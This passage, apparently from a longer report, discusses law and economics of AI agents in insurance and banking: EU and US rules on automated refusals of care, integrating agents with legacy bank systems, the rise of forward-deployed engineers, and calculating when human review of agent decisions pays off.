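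In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will pay their debts. According to the lawyers Clark and Grentzenberg, a bank had refused a man's loan application primarily because of a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, not the agency, the National Law Review reports. Had the Court accepted this, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether national law allowed an exception, according to the law firm Michalsons.

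The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, but the same reasoning could apply within a single firm. If an employee follows an agent's recommendation 99 times out of 100, a customer could argue that the agent made the decision and the employee only signed it. This argument is easier to make when the agent is more accurate, because even a conscientious employee has fewer reasons to disagree. The firm may need records of what the employee read, and of the cases where they changed the result, to show that they took a real part in the decision.

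Article 22 is stricter about health data. A firm may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets an insurer automate a decision under an insurance contract if the decision grants the customer's request. Under this exception, the insurer may automate a full or partial refusal only when it applies binding fee rules for medical treatment, and the customer can ask for a person to step in.

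### Refusals of care in the United States

Many US health insurers require doctors to get approval before providing certain treatments, a process called prior authorisation. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The insurer may still use AI to help, but the tool must not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

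The law is less clear about approvals. The ban lists denial, delay and modification but not approval, which suggests that an agent may approve a request by itself. However, the next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, and an approval arguably includes one. That sentence refers to an older provision under which only clinicians may deny or modify requests, so it seems better to read it as covering only those decisions. An insurer can therefore probably let its agent approve requests. It should be more careful about delay, because an agent that keeps asking for documents could hold up care without refusing it.

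Several other states passed similar laws in 2025, but small differences in wording affect how an insurer can divide work between an agent and a clinician. Maryland's law closely follows California's. Nebraska's, in force since January 2026, prohibits using AI as the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to individually review each such denial, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas goes further and prohibits an automated system from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", though it allows AI for administrative support. An agent in Nebraska could therefore recommend a denial for a clinician to consider, but in Texas it would be safer to have the agent collect the records and leave the conclusion to the clinician.

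Medicare, the federal program mainly for people aged 65 and over, has a similar rule for the private insurers that run its Medicare Advantage plans. If a plan expects to refuse all or part of a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the case first. Approvals do not require this review. If the patient appeals, a physician who took no part in the first decision must decide the appeal.

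In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare confirmed that plans may use AI to help make coverage decisions if they take account of each patient's circumstances. For example, a plan can't stop paying for a nursing home on day 17 just because software predicted that similar patients leave by then. In WISeR, a trial the agency later designed for traditional Medicare, technology companies use AI to screen requests for selected treatments in six states, but licensed clinicians decide on refusals there too.

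Because the rules cover only refusals, they require relatively little review. The health research organisation KFF counted nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. The insurers refused 3.2 million requests, or 6.4%, in whole or in part. Even if all of these refusals were on medical grounds, the rules would require a clinician only in those cases. A better agent could reduce the number of refusals by finding records that justify an approval, and could shorten the clinician's preparation, but any remaining refusal on medical grounds would still need a clinician, however accurate the agent was.

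### Federal limits on the state laws

The federal government has tried to restrain state AI laws in general. A proposed moratorium on them failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so releasing insurers from SB 1120 would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

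Congress would also have to draft such an act carefully. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a general federal statute does not normally displace a state law that regulates insurance unless the statute specifically concerns insurance. A ban on state "AI laws" also might not reach California's older rule that no individual other than a clinician may deny or modify a request, because that rule does not mention AI. An insurer might reply that software is not an "individual", but it would have to argue that the rule lets software do what it forbids employees who are not clinicians to do.

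Older federal laws already limit the state rules much more. States may regulate Medicare Advantage plans only on licensing and solvency, so SB 1120 does not apply to them. States also cannot apply their insurance laws to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most US workers who get health insurance through their jobs. The main federal rule on claims under employer plans requires a health professional only when a patient appeals a refusal that involved medical judgment. Under that rule alone, an agent could issue the first refusal by itself.

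### One request for treatment approval

In this hypothetical case, a doctor asks an insurer to approve an MRI scan of a patient's knee and twelve sessions of physiotherapy. The insurer's agent confirms that the patient is insured, collects the medical records and compares them with the insurer's criteria. The physiotherapy meets the criteria, but the scan does not because the patient has tried other treatment for only four of the required six weeks.

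The table shows what the agent may do without a person under each set of rules.

| Action | California insurer (SB 1120) | Medicare Advantage plan | Private insurer in the EU | Public health authority in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect records and check that the patient is insured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve twelve sessions | Probably | Yes | Only under a GDPR exception | Only under a GDPR exception, with AI Act oversight |
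| Approve eight sessions instead of twelve | No, a clinician decides | No, a clinician reviews first | Only under a GDPR exception | Only under a GDPR exception, with AI Act oversight |
| Refuse the scan as medically unnecessary | No, a clinician decides | No, a clinician reviews first | Only under a GDPR exception | Only under a GDPR exception, with AI Act oversight |
| Refuse because the patient's coverage has ended | Probably | Yes | Only under a GDPR exception | Only under a GDPR exception, with AI Act oversight |
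| Decide a challenge to the medical refusal | No, a clinician decides | No, a new physician decides | No, if the patient asks for a person | No, if the patient asks for a person |

The American rules depend on the reason for a refusal. An agent may refuse a request because the patient's coverage has ended, since this is not a medical judgment, although a mistake about coverage can also deprive the patient of the scan. Article 22 of the GDPR depends on how much the decision affects the person, and it covers favorable decisions too. The European columns are based on the assumption that decisions about the scan and the sessions have a significant effect. An insurer in Germany could let the agent approve the physiotherapy under the national exception, but to refuse the scan it would need explicit consent or a human decision, because the six-week criterion is not a fee rule.

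Whether the AI Act treats an agent as high-risk depends on who uses it. A public authority's agent is high-risk because it determines who gets health care, so the authority will need trained overseers once the rules apply. The Commission's draft would probably treat a private insurer's agent as claims management and exclude it from the high-risk category, even if the software and the patient's condition were the same.

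Suppose the records also include a scanned letter in which the doctor notes that the knee locks, and the insurer's criteria allow an immediate scan for a locking knee. A weak agent misses the letter and passes the request to a clinician as a likely refusal. A better agent reads the letter and approves the scan, and in California or under Medicare Advantage the insurer then probably doesn't need a clinician. If there is no letter, a clinician has to consider the case no matter how good the agent is.

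### Should the law insist on a person?

If the law required a clinician only because the agent makes mistakes, it should drop the requirement once the agent makes fewer mistakes than a clinician does. Supporters of a fixed human role therefore need reasons that do not depend on accuracy. One is dignity, since a patient who may lose an important treatment deserves to have a person consider their case. This supports requiring a conversation with the patient more than it supports requiring a clinician's signature, because the patient usually never meets the insurer's reviewer, and a reviewer who barely looks at the file shows the patient no more respect than leaving the decision to software would.

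Another reason is that people must be able to contest a decision before someone with the power to change it. Providing a person only for those who appeal would seem to satisfy this, and would be much cheaper than having a clinician review every refusal, but few people appeal. KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023, although 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it doesn't follow that four-fifths of all refusals were wrong. Still, it seems likely that many patients who would have won never appealed, and a review before the refusal protects them too.

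A named person also gives the public someone to hold responsible. A physician can lose a licence or have to explain a refusal under oath. However, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A physician who must handle hundreds of refusals a day could be blamed in this way, while the managers who set that pace would not be.

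The main objection to these requirements is that the human role can become a formality. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A fairly simple program had flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care. Even so, the case shows that a person can sign off on a decision with very little review. The legal scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require, and that the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable.

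Legislators can specify what the reviewer must do as well as who must review. SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the patient's history, and Arizona's law requires independent judgment. Regulators could then look at how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they disagree with the agent. They would need to interpret these figures carefully, because a reviewer who never disagrees might be inattentive or might have an excellent agent. Test cases with deliberate mistakes would help to distinguish the two. Green would go further and require public agencies to show that the proposed human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

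The case for requiring insurers to involve a person seems good when they refuse medical care, because the harm can be serious and most patients never appeal. It is much weaker for approvals, which give the patient what the doctor asked for. Even for refusals, a law that requires only a clinician's name on the decision may add a salary to the insurer's costs without giving the patient a real review.

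## Project reports and hiring data on connecting agents to old systems

Before anyone can supervise an agent, someone has to connect it to the firm's records. In 2026, AI companies and their investors committed billions of dollars to supplying engineers for this work. AI can already write much of the code, but a bank must also decide what the agent may change, which of two conflicting records is right, and what its policy means in unusual cases.

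### Connecting the postponement agent

At the hypothetical bank, the work might go through eight steps, though in practice they overlap.

1. Engineers map the real workflow. They sit beside the employees who handle postponements and note what those employees do, which often differs from the manual. Here, staff also open a second screen to see whether a payment is already on its way. If the engineers follow the manual and miss that habit, the agent will postpone a payment that the bank collects the next morning anyway.

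2. The bank gives the agent its own identity with narrow permissions. If the agent borrowed an employee's login, the records would show that employee's name beside the agent's changes. The agent needs to read loan records and change due dates. But an old core system may offer only broad permissions, so that any user who can change a due date can also change an interest rate. Engineers then have to put a small program in between that accepts only due-date changes of up to two months. With too much access, the agent can do serious damage after misreading one message. With too little, it may not see that a loan is in legal dispute.

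3. Engineers connect the agent to the system of record. The cleanest way is an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to send requests to another, but it may not cover the change the agent needs to make. If the core has no suitable API, engineers can write middleware, a program that translates the agent's request into the format the nightly batch expects. Middleware can lose the core's reply after the core has accepted a request, and if the agent then tries again, the customer may get two postponements. The agent can also operate the same screens as a clerk, where an unexpected pop-up window may cause it to type a date into the wrong field.

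4. Engineers and staff clean and match the data. The app identifies the customer by an email address, while the core has an account number and "LOPEZ M A". If 0.5% of the bank's 40,000 car loans are linked to the wrong app profile, the agent could change the wrong person's loan in 200 cases.

5. Employees write down the unwritten rules, such as the meaning of the "7" in the comment field. One way to find such rules is to ask why staff departed from the manual in past cases. The person who knows may have retired, or two experienced employees may give different answers. A manager then has to choose one, because the agent will apply it to everyone.

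6. The bank builds test cases from past decisions. Suppose the agent processes 500 old requests and reaches a different result from the original employee in 40. A senior employee reviews the 40 and finds that the agent was wrong in 18, the original employee was wrong in 12, and the policy is unclear in 10. The agent matched the record 92% of the time, but the bank can't state its accuracy until someone settles the unclear cases. Some of the 460 matching decisions may also be wrong, and few of the 500 will involve unusual loans.

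7. The agent runs beside staff without effect, an arrangement engineers call shadow mode. It receives live requests and records what it would have done, while employees go on making the decisions. This can expose out-of-date balances and system outages, which don't show up in old cases. A two-week trial could still miss the month-end rush, and it doesn't test the conversation, because no customer replies to the agent's offers.

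8. The bank widens the agent's authority. An employee might approve every postponement at first, and later only those for borrowers who are already behind. The bank also needs a rule for narrowing the authority again if errors rise. It may extend the authority too far after seeing only easy cases, or find that the employees who could take the work back have moved to other jobs.

Vendors describe a similar process in less detail. In a typical OpenAI (2026) project, engineers look for the most valuable uses of AI, choose a few workflows with the customer and then connect the models to the customer's "data, tools, controls, and business processes". The Product Journey's blog post *The Forward-Deployed Engineer Is the New Management Consultant* lists what a demonstration leaves out, including permissions, audit trails, undocumented dependencies between systems, and exceptions whose reasons nobody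 wrote down. An agent can therefore look finished in a demonstration when most of the steps above have not begun.

### Named projects and who reported them

BBVA, a Spanish bank, had spent months building a credit-risk tool when an engineer from OpenAI joined the project. The engineer proposed a new design, in which some agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%. The figures come from Fran Martínez López, BBVA's head of risk transformation, and appeared in a Wall Street Journal report. 赵 (Zhao) summarised the report for Chinese readers in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*.

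BBVA has an interest in OpenAI's success because it and Goldman Sachs are investors in the company that OpenAI set up to do this kind of work, according to American Banker's *What BBVA and Goldman Sachs get from their new bet on OpenAI*. The figures may still be right, but they are hard to interpret because Zhao doesn't define accuracy or say how many cases were tested. As the 500 old requests illustrate, a bank can get quite different percentages depending on who decides what counts as correct.

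If the figures are right, the improvement is large, with errors falling from more than 40% of cases to 20%. But if analysts can't tell which answers are wrong, they have to check all of them. The project is decent evidence that an experienced engineer can fix a tool that a bank's own team could not get to work, but not that the tool can work without supervision. BBVA was still looking for better controls in October 2026, when it was exploring OpenShell, open software from the chipmaker Nvidia for setting limits on agents and monitoring their decisions, according to iProUP's *BBVA se une con NVIDIA para controlar que los agentes de IA* (2026).

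Some of BBVA's other successes required much less integration. BBVA describes an assistant that helps nine lawyers with the more than 40,000 legal questions they receive each year through branch managers. In Peru, more than 3,000 employees use an internal assistant that cut the time to handle a query from 7.5 minutes to about one minute, according to eWeek's *BBVA and OpenAI Seal Alliance for AI-Powered Banking*. Tools like these mainly find and summarise information for an employee. An agent that changes due dates also has to record the change correctly in the ledger, so the bank should not expect the same savings for the same effort.

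First Internet Bank, in Indiana, used agents to check whether small-business loan applications met the rules of a federal loan program. A review that had taken eight to ten hours now takes less than one, a cut of 87%, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). An 87% cut would actually leave slightly more than an hour, but the saving is large if the bank measured it fairly. As the headline indicates, the bank hopes to use the time to make more loans, so the labor per loan may fall a good deal without anyone losing a job.

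The Brazilian bank Itaú offered its AI assistant to about 300,000 customers in a first phase and aimed to reach its whole customer base by the end of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026). The bank also built a platform for governing its AI systems, which OpenAI credits with making the expansion possible. OpenAI published the account as a customer story, with a button for contacting its sales team, so it was unlikely to choose a project that had failed.

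The German insurer Allianz reported in 2025 that a team of seven agents had cut the time to process and settle food-spoilage claims in Australia by 80%. An employee still made the final decision on each payment. Allianz chose simple claims of less than 500 Australian dollars, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would handle a disputed claim for a house fire.

A hospital case shows the human side of integration better, because outside researchers studied it. In 2018, Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a prediction model rather than an agent, to predict which emergency patients would develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins found that nurses did much of the work of fitting it into the hospital. The nurses watched the scores and phoned emergency doctors, often about patients the nurses had never seen. They had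 to learn how to do this without seeming to overrule the doctors, which an engineer could not have worked out for them in advance.

### Engineers who work at the customer's office

Banks can do this work themselves, hire consultants or bring in the vendor's forward-deployed engineers. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) traces the role to Palantir, a US data software company. Palantir sent programmers to work beside customers who knew their field but could not write software. One of its job listings compares the role to that of a start-up's chief technology officer, according to *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026). The engineer might process large amounts of data, write a web application and speak with the customer's executives on the same day.

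Job postings for such engineers have increased rapidly. Rijo reports that postings on the job site Indeed rose more than 800% in nine months of 2025. Fore cites data from the labor-market firm Lightcast showing that postings from January to August 2026 were up more than 1,000% from the same months of 2025, compared with 13% for technology jobs in general. The median advertised salary was more than $188,000, about 30% more than for an ordinary software engineer.

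These percentages are so high partly because the starting numbers were small. Indeed listed 5,330 of these jobs in April 2026, up from 643 a year earlier, a 729% rise that LeadDev's *The rise of the forward-deployed engineer (FDE)* (2026) also reports. By comparison, US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April, according to *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026). Postings also don't always lead to hires, and employers can give existing jobs a fashionable new name. LeadDev finds that the title is spreading faster than any clear definition of it, and reports that Palantir calls most imitations "a half measure".

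The investment is stronger evidence that this is more than a change of name. In May 2026 OpenAI launched a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo), with more than $4 billion in initial investment. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) notes that the investors include McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini, consulting firms that could lose business to DeployCo. DeployCo started with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from Tomoro, a firm OpenAI agreed to buy. A second purchase brought the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

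A week before DeployCo was announced, Anthropic announced its own venture, backed by about $1.5 billion (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman planned to invest about $300 million each and Goldman Sachs about $150 million, according to CRN, which leaves roughly $450 million for other investors. The venture is aimed at mid-sized organisations, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build and run advanced AI systems themselves, according to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026). The announcement describes engineers building tools for paperwork and prior authorisation at a network of physician practices, but this is an illustration, not a completed project.

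Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, followed on June 30 with $1 billion for a similar unit. It planned to send each customer a team of five or six engineers for cycles of roughly 45 days, according to Quartz (2026). Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* gives a total of about $9 billion from four companies between May 4 and July 15, including $2.5 billion from Microsoft. Some of that money won't pay for engineers' time at customers' offices. OpenAI, for instance, will use part of its share to buy other firms.

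Technical skill may not be enough for the larger projects. Zhao cites Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who doubts that AI companies have the access to boards and senior executives needed to reorganise a business. OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards, but it also put $150 million into a network of partners that includes the consultancies BCG, Bain and Accenture. At the hypothetical bank, an engineer who connects the agent to the ledger would still need a senior manager to change how the loan department works.

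### Support after launch and changes of model

Vendors differ in how they plan to support an agent once it works. Amazon says that its customers will be self-sufficient at the end of a project, with documentation, operating instructions and trained employees. Anthropic's venture plans to support its customers over the long term. Amazon's approach could save the bank money and make it less dependent on one supplier, but the bank's employees would have to do the support work. For example, if the bank decided to allow three postponed payments instead of two, they would have to change the agent's rules and test them.

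Changing the model takes more work. Suppose the supplier gives the bank 60 days' notice that it will retire the model inside the postponement agent. The bank runs its 500 test cases on the replacement. The old model got 488 right and the new one gets 494. The new model corrects ten of the old errors but makes four new ones, two of them on loans in legal dispute. The vendor's engineers adjust the instructions, and the bank runs all 500 cases again, because a change that fixes those four may break others. The bank might then run the new version in shadow mode for a few weeks before letting it change any loans.

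A new model can improve on some tasks and get worse on others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored higher than its predecessor on one widely used test of workplace skills and lower by about as many points on another. Completing the tests also cost 60% more, according to Evident's *New model?*. A bank can't assume that a newer model will be better or cheaper for its own task, so it has to run its own tests. The interviews by Pan and colleagues suggest that some teams would rather keep an old model running.

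A bank might also change models to save money. Evident, which tracks AI use at 50 large banks, found that OpenAI's market share among them fell by 15% in a year, and suggests that banks care more about cost than about having the most advanced model. Changing supplier can be worthwhile, but the bank has to repeat the tests and often rewrite the agent's instructions.

### A lasting need or unfinished products

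Hiring may be booming because integration is a lasting need, since every old bank is different, or because AI companies are using engineers to make up for products that are not ready. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* leans towards the second explanation, attributing the demand to immature AI deployments and the difficulty of managing agents. Forrester's comparison with training wheels suggests that customers will eventually manage without the engineers.

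BBVA's project partly supports this view. The engineer's main contribution was a design in which agents check one another, which a vendor could build into its product once and sell to every bank. Nvidia's OpenShell is a product that provides some of what a bank's engineers would otherwise have to build.

However, a product can't include knowledge specific to one bank, such as what a "7" means in its comment field. Permissions, customer records and exceptions to policy also differ between banks, and these take up much of the work in the eight steps. If this local work is what remains, banks may end up employing the people who do it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a prediction that the vast majority of mid-sized and large companies will hire such engineers themselves.

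Better models could increase the need for integration work. Arnaud Fournier, DeployCo's chief technology officer, told the Journal that the gap between what models can do and how people use them has never been larger, according to Zhao. DeployCo sells help with closing that gap, but the argument is reasonable, because when a model becomes good enough to handle disputes as well as postponements, the bank has a reason to connect it to the dispute system too.

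Failed trials are weaker evidence of a need for more engineers than they appear. The Product Journey cites IDC and Lenovo research in which only four of every 33 AI trials went on to regular use, and attributes the failures to the gap between test conditions and real ones. But a company may also abandon a trial because the task turned out not to be worth automating, which more engineers would not have changed.

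Job postings also cannot settle whether connecting agents to old systems has become easier, because they reflect the total demand for engineers, not the work each project takes. Suppose connecting an agent takes 18 months of one engineer's time, and vendors reduce this to six. If the number of projects then quadruples, the total rises from 18 to 24 engineer-months for each original project, and hiring would grow by a third even though the products had improved.

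In India, Indeed postings for forward deployed engineers were about 19 times as high in June 2026 as a year earlier, but the ratio fell to about 16 in July and just over six in August, according to IANS's *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026). Indeed still concludes that the hiring reflects a deeper change and not just the AI boom. That seems too confident after the ratio fell for two months, though part of the fall could be due to higher numbers in the summer of 2025.

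Labor per project, compared across similar projects, would be better evidence, but those figures are hard to find. Amazon promises to shorten projects "from months to days", yet five or six engineers working for 45 days still put in a combined seven and a half to nine months of labor. OpenAI usually assigns one to five engineers for anything from a few months to several years, according to Zhao. These projects may be too different for a useful comparison. A fair test would compare a vendor's first postponement agent with its tenth, at banks with similar core systems.

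Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the work. Vendors will likely build the common parts into their products, and the job title may well fall out of use. The local part seems likely to last as long as the old systems and their exceptions do, whoever employs the people doing it.

### How much of the work AI can take over

AI helps most clearly with the code. Writing the middleware that passes a due date to the nightly batch suits a coding agent because engineers can specify the format exactly and test the result. Amazon says its unit uses agents in every phase of a project while human engineers guide and verify the work. If the agents save as much time as Amazon hopes, the bank may connect small systems that it would once have left unconnected.

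Coding agents can also help developers rewrite the old core itself. Morgan Stanley told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an internal tool had processed nine million lines of old code and saved its developers an estimated 280,000 hours. The tool produced plain-English descriptions of the code that developers could use to write a modern version. This addresses one of the worst problems with old software, that nobody remembers what it does. The hours saved are based on the bank's own estimate of how long the work would have taken without the tool.

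Even a good translation can leave questions that only the bank can answer. COBOL drops extra decimal places unless the programmer tells it to round. On a balance of $9,137.42 at 8%, a month's interest is $60.916, which an old program may record as $60.91 and a modern replacement as $60.92. A coding agent can find every such difference by running both programs on the same accounts. Someone at the bank must then find out which amount the loan contracts require and whether the bank owes anyone a correction. After the translation, the core would also still post changes overnight unless the bank redesigned the nightly batch and the systems that depend on it.

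Completely replacing a bank's core system can take five years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026). Banks therefore have good reason to look for ways to connect agents to their existing systems.

Standard protocols reduce the number of separate connections. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024, a programmer can write one connector for a system and use it with any AI product that supports the standard. A bank with five AI products and 20 systems might need up to 100 connections without a shared standard, but only 20 connectors if all five products support one. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for financial firms, which it developed with Morgan Stanley, offers about 50 connectors through MCP, according to Fortune (2026).

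Connectors of this kind are most useful for modern products and data services that many firms share. A bank's 1980s loan system won't have one until someone writes it. The standard also leaves the bank to decide what the agent is allowed to do. A connector can let the agent change due dates, but someone still has to rule this out for a loan in legal dispute.

Agents that operate software through its screens could avoid much of the connection work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises that the model can use websites, desktop programs and internal tools without APIs. Companies have long used scripted software "robots" that click in fixed places, but these break when a screen changes. PYMNTS explains that the newer agents read the screen and adjust, much as an employee does. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor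 scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

That is fast progress, but PYMNTS also reported in September that the best AI completed fewer than a third of long, realistic jobs from start to finish. The two figures may come from different tests, or the score may include credit for partly finished tasks. Changing one due date is a much shorter job, so an agent would probably do better at it. Newer models may also have improved on these results. The bank would still want another program to check the date in the ledger afterwards.

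Screens also make it harder to limit the agent's access. If a clerk's screen includes the interest rate, an agent that logs in as a clerk may be able to change it. MarketScale lists what companies have to settle before using such agents widely, including which workflows are suitable, how to keep logs, how to handle identities and passwords, and what happens when a screen changes or a session fails. According to Tecla, direct connections remain faster, more predictable and easier to monitor for many high-volume or high-stakes tasks. The postponement bank might therefore use the screens for a quick trial, then build a direct connection if the number of requests justifies it.

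The table separates the labor that AI can save from what the bank still has to supply.

| Part of the work | What AI can shorten | What the bank still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the workflow | Summarising manuals, interviews and old code | Employees who show what they actually do |
| Access | Writing the program that blocks forbidden changes | A decision on what the agent may read and change |
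| Connection | Most of the code, or nearly all of it if the agent uses screens | Independent confirmation that the ledger is correct |
| Data | Finding records that probably do not match | A decision on which record is right, perhaps after calling the customer |
| Unwritten rules | Finding past cases that depart from the manual | Someone with the authority to choose the rule |
| Tests | Drafting and running cases | The right answer when the policy is unclear |
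| Trial and wider authority | Comparing the agent's proposals with employees' decisions | A manager who accepts the remaining risk |

Faster coding has a limited effect because coding is only part of the project. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, of which 400 are coding. If AI cuts the coding by three-quarters, the project still takes 700 hours, a saving of 30%. Even if coding took no time, 600 hours would remain. To save more, AI has to help with the interviews, data and tests as well. If it also shortened those by a third, the project would take 500 hours. These figures are invented, and the shares would be very different at a bank with good APIs or unusually messy records. But as coding gets faster, more of the remaining time will probably come from the bank's own loan staff and managers, who are usually busy with other work.

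## Calculations and tests of how much human review an agent needs

Once engineers have connected the postponement agent to the ledger, the bank has to decide how many of the agent's proposals an employee should check. That depends on how often the agent is wrong, what a mistake costs, what a check costs, and whether the bank can predict which cases the agent is likely to get wrong. AI models have improved a great deal in the past year, perhaps enough for the bank to stop reviewing some routine cases where mistakes cost little. Where mistakes are expensive, even a very low error rate can justify checking every case.

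### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to handle a request, gets each step right 99% of the time, and fails if any step goes wrong. If a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the agent handles the whole request correctly with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 98% of the time, so an improvement of less than one percentage point per step cuts failures from about 18 in 100 requests to about two. To succeed on 99% of requests, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

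This is a good reason to be wary of long tasks, and many builders limit how many steps an agent may take before a person intervenes. But the steps of a real task are rarely independent.

Agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026) tested models in late 2025 as customer service agents at a simulated online shop for computer parts. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with a space, found nothing, and reported that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched another way. An agent that corrects its mistakes succeeds more often than the formula predicts.

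*LOGIGEN* (2026) warns that small deviations early in a task can set off a chain of errors that the agent can't recover from. The formula counts a request as one failure whether it has one wrong step or ten, although the bank may need much longer to undo ten.

An agent can produce the wrong result even when each of its steps is correct on its own. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set in a fictional bank that automatically rejects a higher credit limit while a customer has a disputed transaction pending. When a customer asked to dispute a payment and then raise the limit, many agents followed that order, so the bank rejected the increase.

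Finally, errors tend to cluster in hard cases. An agent that gets every step wrong in one request out of 100 and every step right in the other 99 still averages 99% per step, but it handles 99% of requests correctly, not 82%. The bank can therefore learn little about how many requests will go wrong from a vendor's figure for accuracy per step, and has to test whole requests.

### When a review pays for itself

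Let e be the share of cases that the agent gets wrong, L the average loss from an error, c the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and k the cost of a review. A review prevents an expected loss of e × c × L and costs k, so it pays when

e > k / (c × L)

Suppose a reviewer who costs the bank $50 an hour spends six minutes on each review, so that a review costs $5, and catches 80% of errors. The table compares a $500 mistake, perhaps a wrong due date that leads to fees, phone calls and a corrected credit report, with a $50,000 mistake on a business loan.

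| | Loss of $500 per error | Loss of $50,000 per error |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate above which review pays | 1.25% | 0.0125% |
| Loss that one review prevents on average, if the agent errs in 2% of cases | $8 | $800 |
| The same, if the agent errs in 0.5% of cases | $2 | $200 |
| Cases without a single error needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the threshold | About 240 | About 24,000 |

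If a new model reduces errors from 2% to 0.5%, the bank can stop reviewing the small cases, because each $5 review would save only $2 on average. It still has reason to review the large cases, where each review would save $200 on average, until the agent errs in fewer than one in 8,000 cases.

The 24,000 cases in the last row of the table would take the bank two years to collect at 1,000 requests a month, and the supplier would probably replace the model before then. Where errors could cause large losses, a bank may have to keep reviewing an agent that is already good enough because the bank can't yet prove that it is.

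Better AI can also make review more worthwhile. If the agent's summary is clear enough to cut a review to two minutes, the cost falls to about $1.67 and the threshold for small cases drops from 1.25% to about 0.4%. Reviewing an agent that errs in 0.5% of cases would then be worthwhile again. Experiments on reviewers also show that a bank can't assume they will catch 80% of errors. If they catch 40%, the threshold for small cases doubles from 1.25% to 2.5%. The bank would then have less reason to pay for reviews, although more errors would reach customers.

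The formula can give the wrong answer if the bank applies it to an average error rate. Suppose a tenth of requests come from customers with two loans, and the agent errs in 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The average is about 1.1%, just below the threshold, so the bank would review no requests, even though each $5 review of a request from a customer with two loans would save $40.

The formula also treats errors as independent. If the agent has misread a rule and is about to send 3,000 wrong due dates to the ledger, an employee who spots one of them can stop the rest. A small daily sample may therefore be worth checking even when reviewing each case would cost more than it saves. The bank also learns its error rate from the sample rather than from complaints. The calculation doesn't apply where the law requires a person, as in California's rule on refusals of care.

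### A test of oversight policies on 16 agents

In September 2026 Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, proposed a way for a firm to work out how much review an agent needs before launch. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. Their method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), starts from a target for reliability that the firm chooses. It then looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets the target:

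minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y

Here π is the oversight policy and C is the expected cost per case, including the agent and the reviewers. R is the share of cases that end up correct, whoever handled them, and Y is the target for that share. A firm can add a limit on rare, severe losses, though Chatrath and colleagues did not use one in their experiment.

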